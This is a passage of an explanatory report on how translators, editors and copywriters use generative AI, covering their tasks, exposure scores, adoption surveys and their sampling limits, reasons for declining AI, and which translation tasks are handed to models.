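# How translators, editors and copywriters use generative AI: tasks handed over, tasks kept, and effects on their work

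## What do translators, editors and copywriters do, and what can a model do of it?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. The kind that translators, editors and copywriters use is almost always a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, rewrite, translate and answer questions. Translators turn written text in one language into written text in another. Editors improve someone else's text before publication, and proofreaders check the nearly finished version for remaining errors. Copywriters write advertising, marketing and other commercial text. People in these jobs can use an LLM at almost any step, but much of their work is finding things out, asking questions and making decisions rather than producing sentences.

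### The work, task by task

Translators read and research a text before they draft a translation. For *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professional translators in January and February 2026. Seven described first reading the whole text to find its technical terms, idioms and tone. Research comes next. One translator from Norwegian into Russian looks up unfamiliar words in a Norwegian dictionary before a bilingual one, to see how they are used in Norwegian. When drafting, the legal and medical translators wanted consistency and literal accuracy, the marketing translators thought about the effect on the reader, and the software translators had to fit their words into the space on the screen. The interviews are useful for describing how translators work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common any practice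 is, because the researchers found participants through personal contacts and social media.

Translation is one of many steps covered by ISO 17100, the international standard titled *Translation services*. The standard has headings for the enquiry, quotation, client agreement and project preparation, followed by translation, check, revision, review, proofreading, final verification and release, and then feedback. *CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of an experimental translation tool, uses seven criteria for checking a translation: meaning, terminology, fluency, style, fit to the intended reader, local conventions, and formatting such as line breaks and placeholders.

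Editing splits up differently. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills*, from the Canadian professional association, separates these jobs:

- Developmental editing (the association's own word is structural editing) reshapes organisation and content: reordering, cutting, clarifying a plot or an argument.
- Stylistic editing works on meaning, flow and tone, sentence by sentence.
- Copyediting corrects grammar, spelling and usage, and keeps names, facts and style consistent.
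- Proofreading comes after layout, and the association warns that it cannot substitute for editing.
- Fact and reference checking compares statements, quotations and citations with the original sources.

People use these names loosely, and one editor may do several of the jobs in a single pass. An editor also has to know when to leave a text alone. Under Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards*, editors should judge when to query the author and when to settle a problem themselves, and should make every change without altering the intended meaning. Both rules matter for LLMs, which rewrite text very readily.

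A copywriter's job begins with a brief. As the careers publisher Vault describes the process, sales and marketing staff supply the product information and help decide the style and length. The copywriter does further research and interviews, studies advertising trends and consumer surveys to find an approach, and writes a draft. The draft goes to the account executive and the client, who often return it for correction until everyone is satisfied.

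### Machine translation, CAT tools and language models

Translators encountered automation long before other people who work with text. Chechelnitsky and colleagues trace proposals for translation by computer back to 1947. In 1966 a US committee known as ALPAC reported that the quality of machine translation was inadequate, even after human correction, and American funding shrank. But the committee thought computer aids for human translators were worth developing, and described two European systems that worked much like a tool translators now use every day.

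A basic computer-assisted translation (CAT) tool splits a text into segments, usually sentences, and stores each one with its human translation in a database called a translation memory. When the same or a similar sentence turns up again, the tool offers the earlier translation. It can also display the client's approved terms. Machine translation (MT), from dedicated systems such as DeepL or Google Translate, generates new translations, including for sentences nobody has translated before. Correcting a machine-translated draft is called post-editing, and it is usually paid at a lower rate than translating from scratch.

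Machine translation (MT) was a research topic for most of its history. *Tecnologies de la traducció per a professionals* (Bowker, Nurminen and Sánchez-Gijón, 2025) dates its wide deployment to the past decade, after the arrival of neural MT, which learns to translate from large collections of examples. The profession's rules have not fully adapted to this change. ISO 17100 does not cover raw machine output plus post-editing, and ISO now lists the standard as due for revision (ISO, 2015).

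LLMs grew partly out of MT research, which produced the transformer, the network design behind them. An MT system translates a text but takes few instructions, while an LLM also accepts a brief, a glossary, an earlier text to imitate or a question about a word. One interviewee who translates app interfaces asks the model to shorten a translation. A translator of Sanskrit and other old Indian languages finds LLMs better than dictionaries for definitions. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026), drawing on earlier surveys, lists terminology, revision, paraphrase and getting the gist of a text among translators' main uses. LLMs rewrite within one language as easily as they translate between two, so they also reached editors and copywriters, who had little use for MT.

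The flexibility of chatbots also causes problems. Wang and colleagues interviewed six professional translators, who all named a general chatbot as their main everyday AI aid and kept CAT tools for projects with an established translation memory. One complained that a chatbot tends to rework a whole passage at once, which makes it hard to tell corrected terms from changes of style, so the translator has to recheck it all. LLMs also hallucinate, producing fluent but made-up statements, terms or sources.

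### One product page from draft to final check

Suppose a German maker of camping gear has a 300-word web page about a gas stove and wants to sell the stove to Americans.

A copywriter wrote the German page from a brief and a data sheet. A model could have generated twenty headlines, or a first draft from the data sheet. The company has stopped calling the stove the lightest in its class because a rival's stove now weighs less, and the model could not have taken this into account unless someone had put it in the brief.

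The translator reads the page and the data sheet, then opens the page in a CAT tool, which splits it into about 25 segments. Four safety sentences match last year's page, so the translation memory supplies their translations. An MT system or an LLM could draft the rest. The translator could instruct the LLM to use American English and a relaxed tone, write "canister" and never "cartridge", and keep the product name under 40 characters. The LLM could also explain an unfamiliar German term or offer three versions of a stiff sentence.

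The translator checks the draft against the German, whether a person or a model wrote it. "Bis zu 60 Minuten" has to stay "up to 60 minutes", because without "up to" the shop would be promising a full 60 minutes. The weight, written as 1,2 kg with a German decimal comma, becomes 2.6 lb. The code that inserts the price must stay unchanged. A model can check the same points, and the translator can then review what it flags.

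An editor then takes over the 300-word text, which needs little developmental editing, perhaps only moving the warning about using the stove in a tent above the recipe ideas. In copyediting, the editor makes sure that a "stove" in one paragraph does not become a "burner" in the next. A model can readily suggest both kinds of change. When checking facts, the editor finds a harder problem: the text gives a burning time of 60 minutes, but the specification box gives 50. A model given both may well catch the contradiction and can word the query to the client, but only the manufacturer can settle which figure is right.

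The proofreader checks the page after layout and finds a picture caption still in German and a link to the wrong stove. A model that can view the page could look for such errors too. Someone then approves the page and takes responsibility for it. As one legal translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues, "you're responsible for whatever you render".

A model could therefore be used at nearly every point in the work, and the useful distinction is how much the professional hands over. Handing a task over means letting the model produce the first version of the result, whoever checks it afterwards. Keeping a task means doing it without the model, or leaving the decision in it to the professional. A translator who lets an LLM draft those 21 segments and then compares each with the German has handed over the drafting but kept the decision on every sentence.

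### Who employs whom, and who chooses the tool

The stove company could hire a freelance translator directly or give the page to a translator on its own staff. It could also go to a language service company, an agency that sells translation and passes much of the work to freelancers. A translator who gets the work through an agency may never speak to the client.

Freelancing is more common in some of these trades than in others. In the United States in 2025, 65 percent of writers and authors were self-employed, compared with 28 percent of interpreters and translators and 9 percent of editors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, *Interpreters and Translators* and *Editors*. These figures are rough guides, since the Bureau counts translators together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, and it counts copywriters together with novelists and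 screenwriters.

The working arrangement affects who decides whether to use AI. Use is chosen when the professional decides on it, as when a freelancer opens ChatGPT to find a better verb. It is imposed when a client, agency or employer requires a tool or sends a machine draft to correct, as when a client sends an editor or copywriter a ChatGPT text and asks them to make it sound human. Bowker and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that some language professionals adopt new tools to improve their own performance while others have to work within a client's or employer's decision.

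The line between chosen and imposed use of AI is not always clear. One in-house translator interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft* described an employer who pressed staff to use AI, partly on the grounds that they could work so much faster. Two others had to use the CAT tools their agencies designated and nothing else, which in effect banned LLMs. Another works in-house at a company that buys translations from agencies, and had begun to receive recognisably AI-generated text from them, so someone else had made the choice to use AI. If a survey's only question is "Do you use AI?", a freelancer who likes the tool and one who would lose the job by refusing it will both answer yes.

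### What exposure scores measure

Researchers have also tried to give each occupation an exposure score, which rates how far AI can assist with or perform the occupation's tasks. The best-known recent scores come from a Microsoft Research paper, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took about 100,000 conversations that Americans had with the chatbot Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities from O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database of what occupations involve, once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what the chatbot did.

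An activity counts for an occupation only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of the activity in the conversations. For every activity that clears this threshold, the researchers multiply three numbers and add up the results:

score = sum of (importance of the activity to the occupation × share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task × share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity)

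The published score is the average of the scores for the user's side and the chatbot's side. Interpreters and translators rank first among 785 occupations, with a score of 0.492. Weighted by importance, 98 percent of their activities pass the threshold. The completion rate is 88 percent, and the chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 57 percent of conversations. Proofreaders, whom the researchers score separately from editors, rank fifteenth, with 0.369. The table lists the scores of the three larger groups alongside the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections.

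| Occupation group | Exposure score | Rank of 785 | Projected change in US jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.492 | 1 | +2% |
| Writers and authors | 0.454 | 3 | little or none |
| Editors | 0.367 | 16 | −1% |

The researchers advise using the scores only to compare occupations. The numbers depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold, so a score of 0.492 does not mean that AI can do 49 percent of a translator's job.

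It also doesn't show that translators use AI. The conversations came from the general public, so a tourist who pasted in a menu could have helped raise the translators' score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which draws on the Microsoft scores and four other sources, also warns that such data do not reveal whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job. A translator whose client forbids chatbots has the same score as one who works in ChatGPT all day. Models have improved a great deal since the data were collected in 2024, so the scores probably understate what a model can now do with a text. But the scores also treat an occupation as a set of separate activities. In the stove example, the query about the burning time depends on the fact check, and the final wording depends on the client's answer. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge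 that their method leaves out the value of these connections between tasks.

Tomlinson and colleagues say it is a mistake to infer that an occupation will lose jobs or pay because AI can perform its tasks. Their example is the cash machine, which automated a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. The same may not happen for translators. If the price of a translation falls, clients may order more translations, or they may use the machine's version and order none. A score built from chatbot conversations cannot show which will happen.

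The projections in the table do not follow the scores either, since the most exposed of the three groups has the best outlook. These are only coarse forecasts, though. The Bureau expects AI to dampen demand for writers. It expects computer tools to make translators more efficient without fully automating most of their jobs, and some of the growth it foresees for interpreters and translators comes from sign language interpreting over video. The projected 2 percent growth is therefore weak evidence about written translation in either direction.

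## How many use generative AI, and why do others decline?

Professional bodies, software companies and researchers have asked translators, editors and people in neighbouring trades whether they use AI at work, which exposure scores cannot show. The reported share who do ranges from 14 percent to 99.1 percent. In the polls from 2025 and 2026, about half or more of respondents use AI in some form. But the polls differ in what they count as AI, and most reached people who were easy to find and willing to answer.

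### The figures from 2023 to 2026

Early surveys gave widely different figures. CEATL (2024), the European council of literary translators' associations, surveyed about 1,500 literary translators in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Half had chosen to use AI tools on a literary translation, most of them only a few times and for single phrases or sentences. In January 2024, 14 percent of 500 language professionals used generative AI for work, according to Intelligent Editing's *The Complex Truth About AI and Language Professionals*. In a survey the same month by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 37 percent of translators had used generative AI to support their work, according to Book Business' *Survey finds generative AI proving major threat to the work of translators*. Michael Farrell's survey of early 2024 put the share at 29.4 percent, according to AUSIT's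 *Survey reveals mixed feelings among translators about GenAI tools*. In April, Slator (2024), which covers the language industry, surveyed more than 750 translators and found that two-thirds had used AI in their translation work during the previous 12 months.

The figures of 14 percent and two-thirds, three months apart, come from organisations that asked different people different questions, so they don't show a trend in use.

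The Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, has run the same poll twice among its members and other linguists. *Generative AI in Translation*, by Hebblethwaite, the institute's head of membership, reported the 2025 results from 134 respondents: 31 percent used generative AI professionally, 18 percent used it only for personal tasks, 13 percent had tried it and stopped, and 38 percent had never used it. A year later, *Generative AI, one year on* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) found that users outnumbered non-users for the first time. A third of respondents had never used it and 9 percent had stopped, which leaves about 58 percent as users. The share using it only for personal tasks also fell slightly, so professional use must have risen to more than 40 percent.

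The 9-point rise in the share of users could be due to chance. In a random sample of 134 people, a share near 50 percent can easily be off by 8 points in either direction. If the second poll was about as large as the first, the two could differ by 12 points with no real change in use. A rise is still believable, because use was growing among workers in general. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI at their workplace fell from 58 percent in April 2025 to 45 percent in November. But the institute's polls are too small to show how fast use is changing among linguists.

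Other recent polls found higher shares. In November and December 2025, TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University, surveyed 155 communication professionals, almost all in Denmark, including copywriters, speechwriters, journalists and PR advisers. It found that 92 percent used AI tools in their work. Among writing professionals more broadly, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Writer Survey* (2025) found a share of 61 percent. Results of its successor, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), are due early in 2027.

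The highest figure comes from China, where 99.1 percent of professional translators use "human-machine" translation, according to the Chinese translation industry's 2026 report. The dean of a Beijing translation school cited the report in a newspaper article, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026).

The newest poll, an international survey of lexicographers, who write dictionaries, drew 141 responses between late September and early November 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *Survey finds most lexicographers use AI but value dictionaries’ reliability* (2026), 63 percent use AI at work, 18 percent plan to start and 19 percent do not use it.

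| Source | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEATL | Oct 2023 | about 1,500 literary translators | ever used AI tools on a literary translation, by choice | half |
| Intelligent Editing | Jan 2024 | 500 language professionals | uses generative AI for work | 14% |
| Book Business | Jan 2024 | translators in the Society of Authors' survey | has used generative AI to support work | 37% |
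| Slator | Apr 2024 | over 750 translators | used AI in translation work in the past 12 months | two-thirds |
| Hebblethwaite | 2025 | 134 linguists | uses generative AI, at work or privately | 49% |
| TEXT | Nov–Dec 2025 | 155 communication professionals | uses AI tools at work | 92% |
| Hebblethwaite | 2026 | linguists | uses generative AI, at work or privately | about 58% |
| 樊 | 2026 | professional translators in China | uses "human-machine" translation | 99.1% |
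| Daily Baltic | Sept–Nov 2026 | 141 lexicographers | uses AI at work | 63% |

Translators top the rankings of exposure to AI, but the linguists in the British polls do not use it much more than other workers do. In a November 2025 NORC survey of 1,090 American adults, 55 percent said they used AI at work at least occasionally. The institute's survey some months later found that 58 percent used AI, but that figure includes people who use it only in their private lives. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ.

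### Why the figures differ

Asking people whether they use "AI" rather than "generative AI" can double the share who say yes. In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, 73 percent of British adults surveyed had used AI in the past month, but only 35 percent had used generative AI.

The difference matters a great deal for translators because MT is also a form of AI. Slator counted both chatbots and AI that translators used through translation management systems, the software agencies use to run projects. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) told respondents that "AI-based translation tools" meant both neural MT and generative AI. In a report on the African language industry, 85 percent use "AI or AI-assisted technologies", according to MultiLingual's *ALCA's First Industry Report Finds 85% AI Adoption*. A translator who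 corrects DeepL drafts but has never used generative AI would count as a user under any of these definitions, but as a non-user in the institute's poll.

This explains much of the Chinese figure. A translator who corrects a machine draft from an agency is doing "human-machine" translation, even if they didn't want the draft. In the same industry report, companies deliver about 40 percent of their translation tasks as post-edited MT and nearly 30 percent fully automatically. With machine output that common, 99.1 percent is believable as the share of translators who have to deal with it, but it is almost no evidence of how many choose to use an LLM.

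The share of people counted as AI users also depends on the frequency of use required. In a poll of 23,717 employed Americans, 50 percent used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28 percent at least a few times a week and 13 percent daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*. The Danish figure likewise falls from 92 percent for any use to about half for daily use. The institute's categories don't record frequency, so a translator who asks a chatbot about one term a month counts the same as one who drafts every job with it.

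How an organisation recruits respondents can push the result up or down. Intelligent Editing mostly surveyed users of PerfectIt, its own checking program, and concedes that the sample is not representative. These people are good with language technology but had chosen a tool without AI, which may help to explain the low 14 percent. TEXT recruited through Rhetor, a rhetoric consultancy, and 71 percent of the professionals it reached had received some training in AI. Copywriters without that training may well use AI less. Gotham Ghostwriters relied on its sponsors to distribute its survey.

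For polls of the general public, Verian (2026) restricts its British panel to people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master database. This is expensive but usually gives better data than a panel anyone can join. It is hard to sample translators or copywriters this way because in most countries people can take up either trade without registering anywhere, so there is no complete list to draw from.

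### What 175 answers from 2,750 people can show

Quebec comes closer to having a list of translators, because translators there can join a professional association that awards the title of certified translator. In November 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of its roughly 2,750 members to a survey they expected to take 45 minutes. By the end of December, 499 members had started it and 175, or 6.4 percent of those invited, had finished.

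Suppose the questionnaire had asked whether people use generative AI, and 60 percent (an invented figure) of the 175 respondents had said yes. The survey would have found 105 users and 70 non-users, and 2,575 people would not have answered.

- If none of the silent members use generative AI, the true share is 105 ÷ 2,750, or about 4 percent.
- If all of them use it, the true share is (105 + 2,575) ÷ 2,750, or about 97 percent.

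Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about the people who did not respond. The usual formula for the margin of error would give 60 percent plus or minus 7 points, but this overstates the survey's precision because the formula is meant for random samples, and the 175 respondents chose to take part.

Both 4 percent and 97 percent are implausible, and fairly mild assumptions narrow the range. If users were twice as likely as non-users to finish the questionnaire, the true share would be 43 percent. In that case, the 105 users who finished would be about 9 percent of all users, and the 70 non-users about 4.5 percent of all non-users. If non-users were twice as likely to finish, the true share would be 75 percent. Even under these assumptions, users could be either a minority or a large majority.

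It is hard to tell which way the surveys are biased. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that independent translators may be especially motivated to respond because AI threatens them more. People who enjoy the tools may be equally keen to talk about them. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents who gave their years of experience had worked for 21 years or more, and only 2.2 percent for two years or less, so the survey barely covers newcomers. Most such surveys also miss translators who have left the profession for lack of work.

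A large number of respondents doesn't solve this problem. Stringer (2026), in *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025*, describes a report with input from nearly 2,000 professionals, produced for RWS, which sells translation services and software. When a survey spreads through an open link, nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, so even the 4-to-97 calculation is impossible.

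### Poor output, correction time and lack of interest

The institute's polls are more useful for the reasons than for the percentages, because respondents answered in their own words. Hebblethwaite quotes these comments without counting them, and some people gave four or five reasons, so the polls don't show how the reasons rank or how many people would change their minds if one reason no longer applied.

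Some people tried a model and found it useless. One linguist in the 2026 poll had read how amazing the tools were and was "very disappointed". In 2023, CEATL found that about 70 percent of its literary translators considered AI hardly useful or not useful at all for their work. This reason for declining goes out of date faster than the others, because someone who gave up in 2023 was judging that year's models. The institute's leaders have changed their minds about one weakness. In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026*, Aboelezz, Hebblethwaite and Worne (2026) wrote that linguists have long told the public that AI is weak outside the European languages, but that this is probably out of date for more and more languages.

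Despite better models, the lexicographers, answering in the autumn of 2026, still mentioned weaker results in languages such as Macedonian and Maltese. Overall, they were fairly satisfied, with 59 percent calling the translation suggestions good, 35 percent average and 6 percent poor. These ratings may be too high, since people who find a tool poor tend to stop using it. An LLM also has to work better than the software a translator already owns. One respondent in 2025 dropped an LLM tool because it was awkward to set up and produced worse rough drafts than DeepL.

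Others say that correcting a machine's text takes longer than writing their own. 郭's *翻訳業 2025O社*, a report on an interview about the Japanese translation business, gives a reason. The most laborious part of translating is understanding the original exactly. Post-editors still have to do that, and they also have to compare the original with the machine's version, which the report estimates is twice the work of translating by hand. The estimate comes from one interview and concerns post-editing of machine translation, but the reasoning also applies to a draft from an LLM. If a translator needs two hours to understand a contract and one hour to write the translation, a machine draft can save at most the one hour, and the comparison will take up part of it.

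Better models could weaken this objection by producing drafts that need less rewriting, but they probably wouldn't remove it, because translators who are responsible for every sentence would still have to read every sentence. The objection also applies only to people who would use the model for drafting. In the comments on the 2026 poll, research and terminology are the uses mentioned most often, and for those tasks a bad suggestion may waste only a few seconds.

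Some people see no reason to start. One respondent in 2025 was close to retirement and hoped to get by with a CAT tool and "the fact that I am human" as a selling point. Better models are unlikely to change this, because someone with steady clients and a few years left to work may never make up the time spent learning a new tool.

### Confidentiality and contracts

A translator who pastes a merger agreement into a public chatbot sends a client's confidential information to another company, which may store it and, depending on its terms, use it to train later models. One respondent in 2025 listed confidentiality first among the reasons for not using AI. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, a summary of the RWS report, found that agencies and corporate clients also had security and compliance concerns. According to 余 and 李 (2026) in *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”*, nearly half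 of companies in China process sensitive information by hand or use encryption.

The confidentiality risk is real, but it doesn't rule out every use of a chatbot. A translator can ask what a German legal term means without sending any of the contract. Many terminology questions are like this, though a single word from a patent or a text about an unannounced product might give something away. A translator who already sends clients' texts to an online machine translation service is taking a similar risk, so confidentiality alone is a weak reason for that person to refuse an LLM.

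Of the objections, a secure system could do most to remove this one. A model that runs on the translator's own computer, or on a server the client controls, does not pass the text to anyone else, but it may be weaker. A comparison of systems in 14 languages, part of *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026)*, points to a trade-off between translation quality and data sovereignty (control over where the data goes) in privacy-sensitive work. The gap in quality should matter less as local models improve.

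Clients may also forbid AI by contract for reasons unrelated to leaks. Illényi (2026) reports in *„Na, rájössz-e, hogy milyen hülyeséget válaszoltam?”* that Hungarian publishers do not allow literary translators to hand a whole translation over to AI. Many of the same translators use AI every day for smaller tasks. Even if a model were perfectly secure and translated perfectly, the ban would apply until the publisher changed it. When a survey counts such a translator as someone who does not draft with AI, that result reflects the publisher's decision as much as the translator's.

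### Copyright, the environment and principle

More than three-quarters of Intelligent Editing's respondents worried in 2024 that major AI companies were abusing copyright. BISG (2026), the organisation of the American book industry, reported that copyright and the use of protected content had become the industry's most significant challenge. Plenty of people use tools whose makers they distrust, but several linguists in the institute's polls say they abstain because the companies trained their models on writers' and translators' work, which they see as theft.

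A model whose makers had paid for their training texts, or had at least asked permission, would answer this objection. A more capable model would not, nor would a local one trained in the same way. Translators also face a second copyright question, about the output. Noriega-Santiáñez and Corpas Pastor (2025), in *Technology and GenAI adoption among literary translators in Spain*, point out that more technology in the creative process can blur who owns the result. This is a practical worry for literary translators who live partly on royalties, and clear law or a clear contract could settle it.

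The environmental objection concerns electricity, water and emissions. One respondent in 2025 cut back after reading about the effects of ChatGPT, and then used it so little that continuing seemed pointless. More efficient models could reduce the environmental impact of each question, but not necessarily the total, since people may ask more questions as a result. Running a model at home moves some of the electricity use out of data centres but does not change the impact of training. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how much energy a translator's own use consumes compared with the rest of the working day, which polls of linguists cannot measure. The objection is perhaps partly about the amount of resources used, which engineers can improve, and partly about not wanting to support an industry.

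Some of the reasons for declining are matters of principle. In slides by Aboelezz and colleagues, one translator says that responsible use of AI in translation means "do not use it". Others object to the low pay of the people who prepare data for AI companies, or think that relying on a model wears down a translator's creativity and skill. Some fear that by using AI they help train their replacement. These objections may grow stronger as models improve, because a better model is a greater threat to translators' jobs and makes it more tempting to stop practising.

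Declining to use AI can also make commercial sense. One linguist in the 2026 poll explicitly tells clients that no AI is involved. If enough clients will pay for that promise, translators have a reason to keep it however well the models work. There is slight evidence of such demand. A games translator told CIOL that various language companies had tried AI for a while and returned to more human-centred work after losing quality and revenue, but this is one person's impression of how other businesses fared.

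### Are the two camps hardening?

Hebblethwaite reads the 2026 poll as showing that differences had hardened. In 2025, many of the people who had never used generative AI wrote, in effect, that it was not for them. In 2026, more of them had a considered, firm position against it. Users had become more exact about what they wanted, accepting AI for terminology but not for drafting. There were fewer people who had tried AI and were unsure about it.

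The percentages fit this reading, since the share who had tried AI and stopped fell from 13 to 9 percent, and the share who used it only for personal purposes also fell. But both the polls and the changes were small, and the two polls may have reached different people. The claim about attitudes is based mainly on written comments, which people with strong views are more likely to leave.

Evidence from elsewhere partly conflicts with this. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked 307 Quebec translators in late 2025 how they felt about AI in their profession, 44 percent had mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. The question also covered MT and asked about the profession rather than the respondents' own habits, so the two findings could both be true. A translator may use a chatbot regularly and still resent how agencies use the same technology. Among the lexicographers,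 nearly half of those not using AI planned to start, so non-users don't seem uniformly opposed to it.

Some people who refuse to use generative AI may not be able to keep refusing. One linguist in the 2026 poll had never used it and did not want to, but worked for a company moving to an "AI-first approach" and was afraid of losing the job.

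## Which tasks do translators hand over, and which do they keep?

When translators use an LLM, they most readily hand over research, such as finding out what a technical term means. Many also ask it for other ways to phrase a sentence. The share who let a model write drafts varies widely between studies, from more than four-fifths of the translators interviewed in one to hardly any in others. In almost every account, the translator still decides on the final wording.

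### Who the most detailed figures describe

*Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown by task, although its main subject is how AI affects translators' professional identity. Between 20 March and 4 April 2025, the two Durham University researchers interviewed 41 translators, 39 Chinese and two British, found through LinkedIn. Nearly two-thirds of the interviewees used generative AI often.

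Between 24 April and 3 June, 358 people then answered a questionnaire. Mao and Zheng excluded 84 who did not use generative AI, along with a few unusable responses, and analysed the remaining 268. About three-quarters of these came from people who translate between English and Chinese.

According to the article, 80.5 percent used AI for terminology and cultural questions, 83 percent for drafting, 75.6 percent for revision and 46.3 percent for feedback on human translations. It does not state whether these are shares of the 41 interviewees or the 268 survey respondents, but they are probably shares of the interviewees. The percentages match 33, 34, 31 and 19 people out of 41, while no whole number of people out of 268, or out of the combined 309, gives 80.5 or 75.6 percent.

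The wording of the questions supports this. The interview guide in Mao and Zheng's appendix has a question about the stages at which people use AI, with terminology, drafting, revision and feedback among the examples. The questionnaire, Durham University's *How GenAI usage influences translators' professional identity (survey)*, groups tasks into two questions rather than covering each one separately. One is about how often people use AI for "simple and repetitive" tasks, which include drafting, and the other is about how often they use it for "complicated" ones, which include creative translation and evaluation.

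The 83 percent is therefore almost certainly 34 people, at least 32 of them Chinese. Only one more person used AI for drafting than for terminology. Even if the 41 had been a random sample, the true share who draft with AI could be anywhere from about 69 to 91 percent.

*A year of ChatGPT* (Rivas Ginel and Moorkens, 2024) reports very different results from an older survey. Two researchers at Dublin City University collected 252 responses, mostly by writing to translators on LinkedIn. The article dates the survey to March and April 2023, but 2024 seems more likely, because the article also places the survey in ChatGPT's second year and the questions were based on online posts that run to November 2023. About 150 respondents had tried ChatGPT at least once.

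| Task | Mao and Zheng, spring 2025 (41 interviewees) | Rivas Ginel and Moorkens, 2023 or 2024 (about 150 who had tried ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding very technical expressions | – | 30% |
| Terminology | 80.5%, including cultural questions | 45%, including summaries and emails |
| Drafting a translation | 83% | 23% |
| Inspiration | – | 53% |
| Rephrasing | – | 41% |
| Revision or proofreading | 75.6% | 14% |
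| Feedback on human translations | 46.3% | – |
| Turning images into text | 26.8% | – |

The columns differ in country, question and date, so the table cannot show how much any one habit has grown.

### Understanding the source

Translators use models to help them read, but none of the studies describes anyone handing over the reading itself. One linguist in the Chartered Institute of Linguists' 2026 poll has Claude summarise large documents. One of Mao and Zheng's interviewees used AI only to get the gist of a text. A translator quoted by Rivas Ginel and Moorkens checked an interpretation by asking ChatGPT questions that began "Does it mean...?"

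*ChatGPT in Professional Translation* (2025) surveyed 94 Chinese translators and interviewed six. One of the main things participants found ChatGPT useful for was understanding complex concepts. This makes sense for specialised texts, because a translator with a language degree may know every word in a sentence about a turbine and still not understand what the turbine does.

Translators keep the decisions about what a translation should achieve, which depend on their reading of the text. One of the 19 translators whom Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed, a specialist in app interfaces, works for a brand with a playful tone. The brand uses wordplay in English, but in Korean the translator might use friendly sentence endings or emojis instead. Another considered moving an absurdist play to an American setting so that the jokes would work. A model could propose either idea, but the interviewees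 saw it as the translator's job to decide whether the brand or the theatre would accept it.

### Terminology and cultural research

Research is the task that the studies most consistently show translators handing to AI. It was "the biggest cluster, by some distance" in the comments that Hebblethwaite collected from linguists in 2026, and 33 of Mao and Zheng's 41 interviewees used AI for it. Chechelnitsky and colleagues found that the translators who had tried LLMs used them mostly as a search tool.

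A translator can hand over the research on a term but keep the choice of term and the wording. Suppose someone translating a pump manual from English into German comes across "grub screw" and asks a model what the part does and what it is called in German. The model's answer describes a small headless screw that holds a part on a shaft, and gives two German names, "Madenschraube" and "Gewindestift". The translator chooses "Gewindestift" because the manufacturer's previous manual uses it, then writes the German sentence without help.

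In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, a translator into Slovak described using it to find the name of a machine part from its first letters and its use, which Google could not do. The suggestions "can be accurate or can be totally wrong", the translator wrote in a post that Rivas Ginel and Moorkens collected. The translator also sometimes asked ChatGPT to explain an English term, then looked for the Slovak equivalent elsewhere.

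People search in different ways. One linguist in Hebblethwaite's poll uses Perplexity, an AI search service, like a thesaurus, to find published examples of different phrasings. An academic translator interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues asks ChatGPT and Claude the same question until their answers converge, and likes answers with links to sources. Another finds new vocabulary with Google's AI Studio but prefers an ordinary Google search for slang trending on TikTok.

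Some translators disapproved of even this use. In 2023, ProZ.com, a website for translators, added ChatGPT to KudoZ, the service where members answer each other's term questions, and arguments about it dominated the site's forums for months. On Facebook, one translator wrote that anyone who looked up a word's meaning in ChatGPT "can’t be taken seriously as a translator", because better and more reliable tools existed. The objection was fair for the models of early 2023, which often invented answers and usually gave no sources. It is weaker now that models can search the web and link to what they find, and the comments from 2026 suggest that many linguists have stopped worrying about it.

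### Drafting

Drafting with AI was normal among Mao and Zheng's interviewees. Many had moved to correcting a model's draft because they found it fluent, consistent and flexible in style. They could also shape the draft by telling the model what the translation was for and asking for changes. About half found the result easier to revise than machine translation. Five described using AI at nearly every stage.

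One interviewee, who manages game translation at a company, had gone further and set up a process in which AI drafts, reviews and revises the text according to company rules. By contrast, seven interviewees preferred to translate from scratch. Seven also did not use AI for drafting, but the article doesn't say whether they were the same people.

In the British poll, however, very few linguists mentioned using AI to produce translations, according to Hebblethwaite, and several ruled it out. One who uses three AI tools for terminology, summaries and writing tips added, "I do not use it for actual translation." Chechelnitsky and colleagues likewise found that their interviewees rarely used LLMs for the translation itself. One did start from suggestions by an LLM built into a CAT tool, then checked and reworked them. Two others gave a model only fragments of sentences, because they felt they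 had less control over anything longer.

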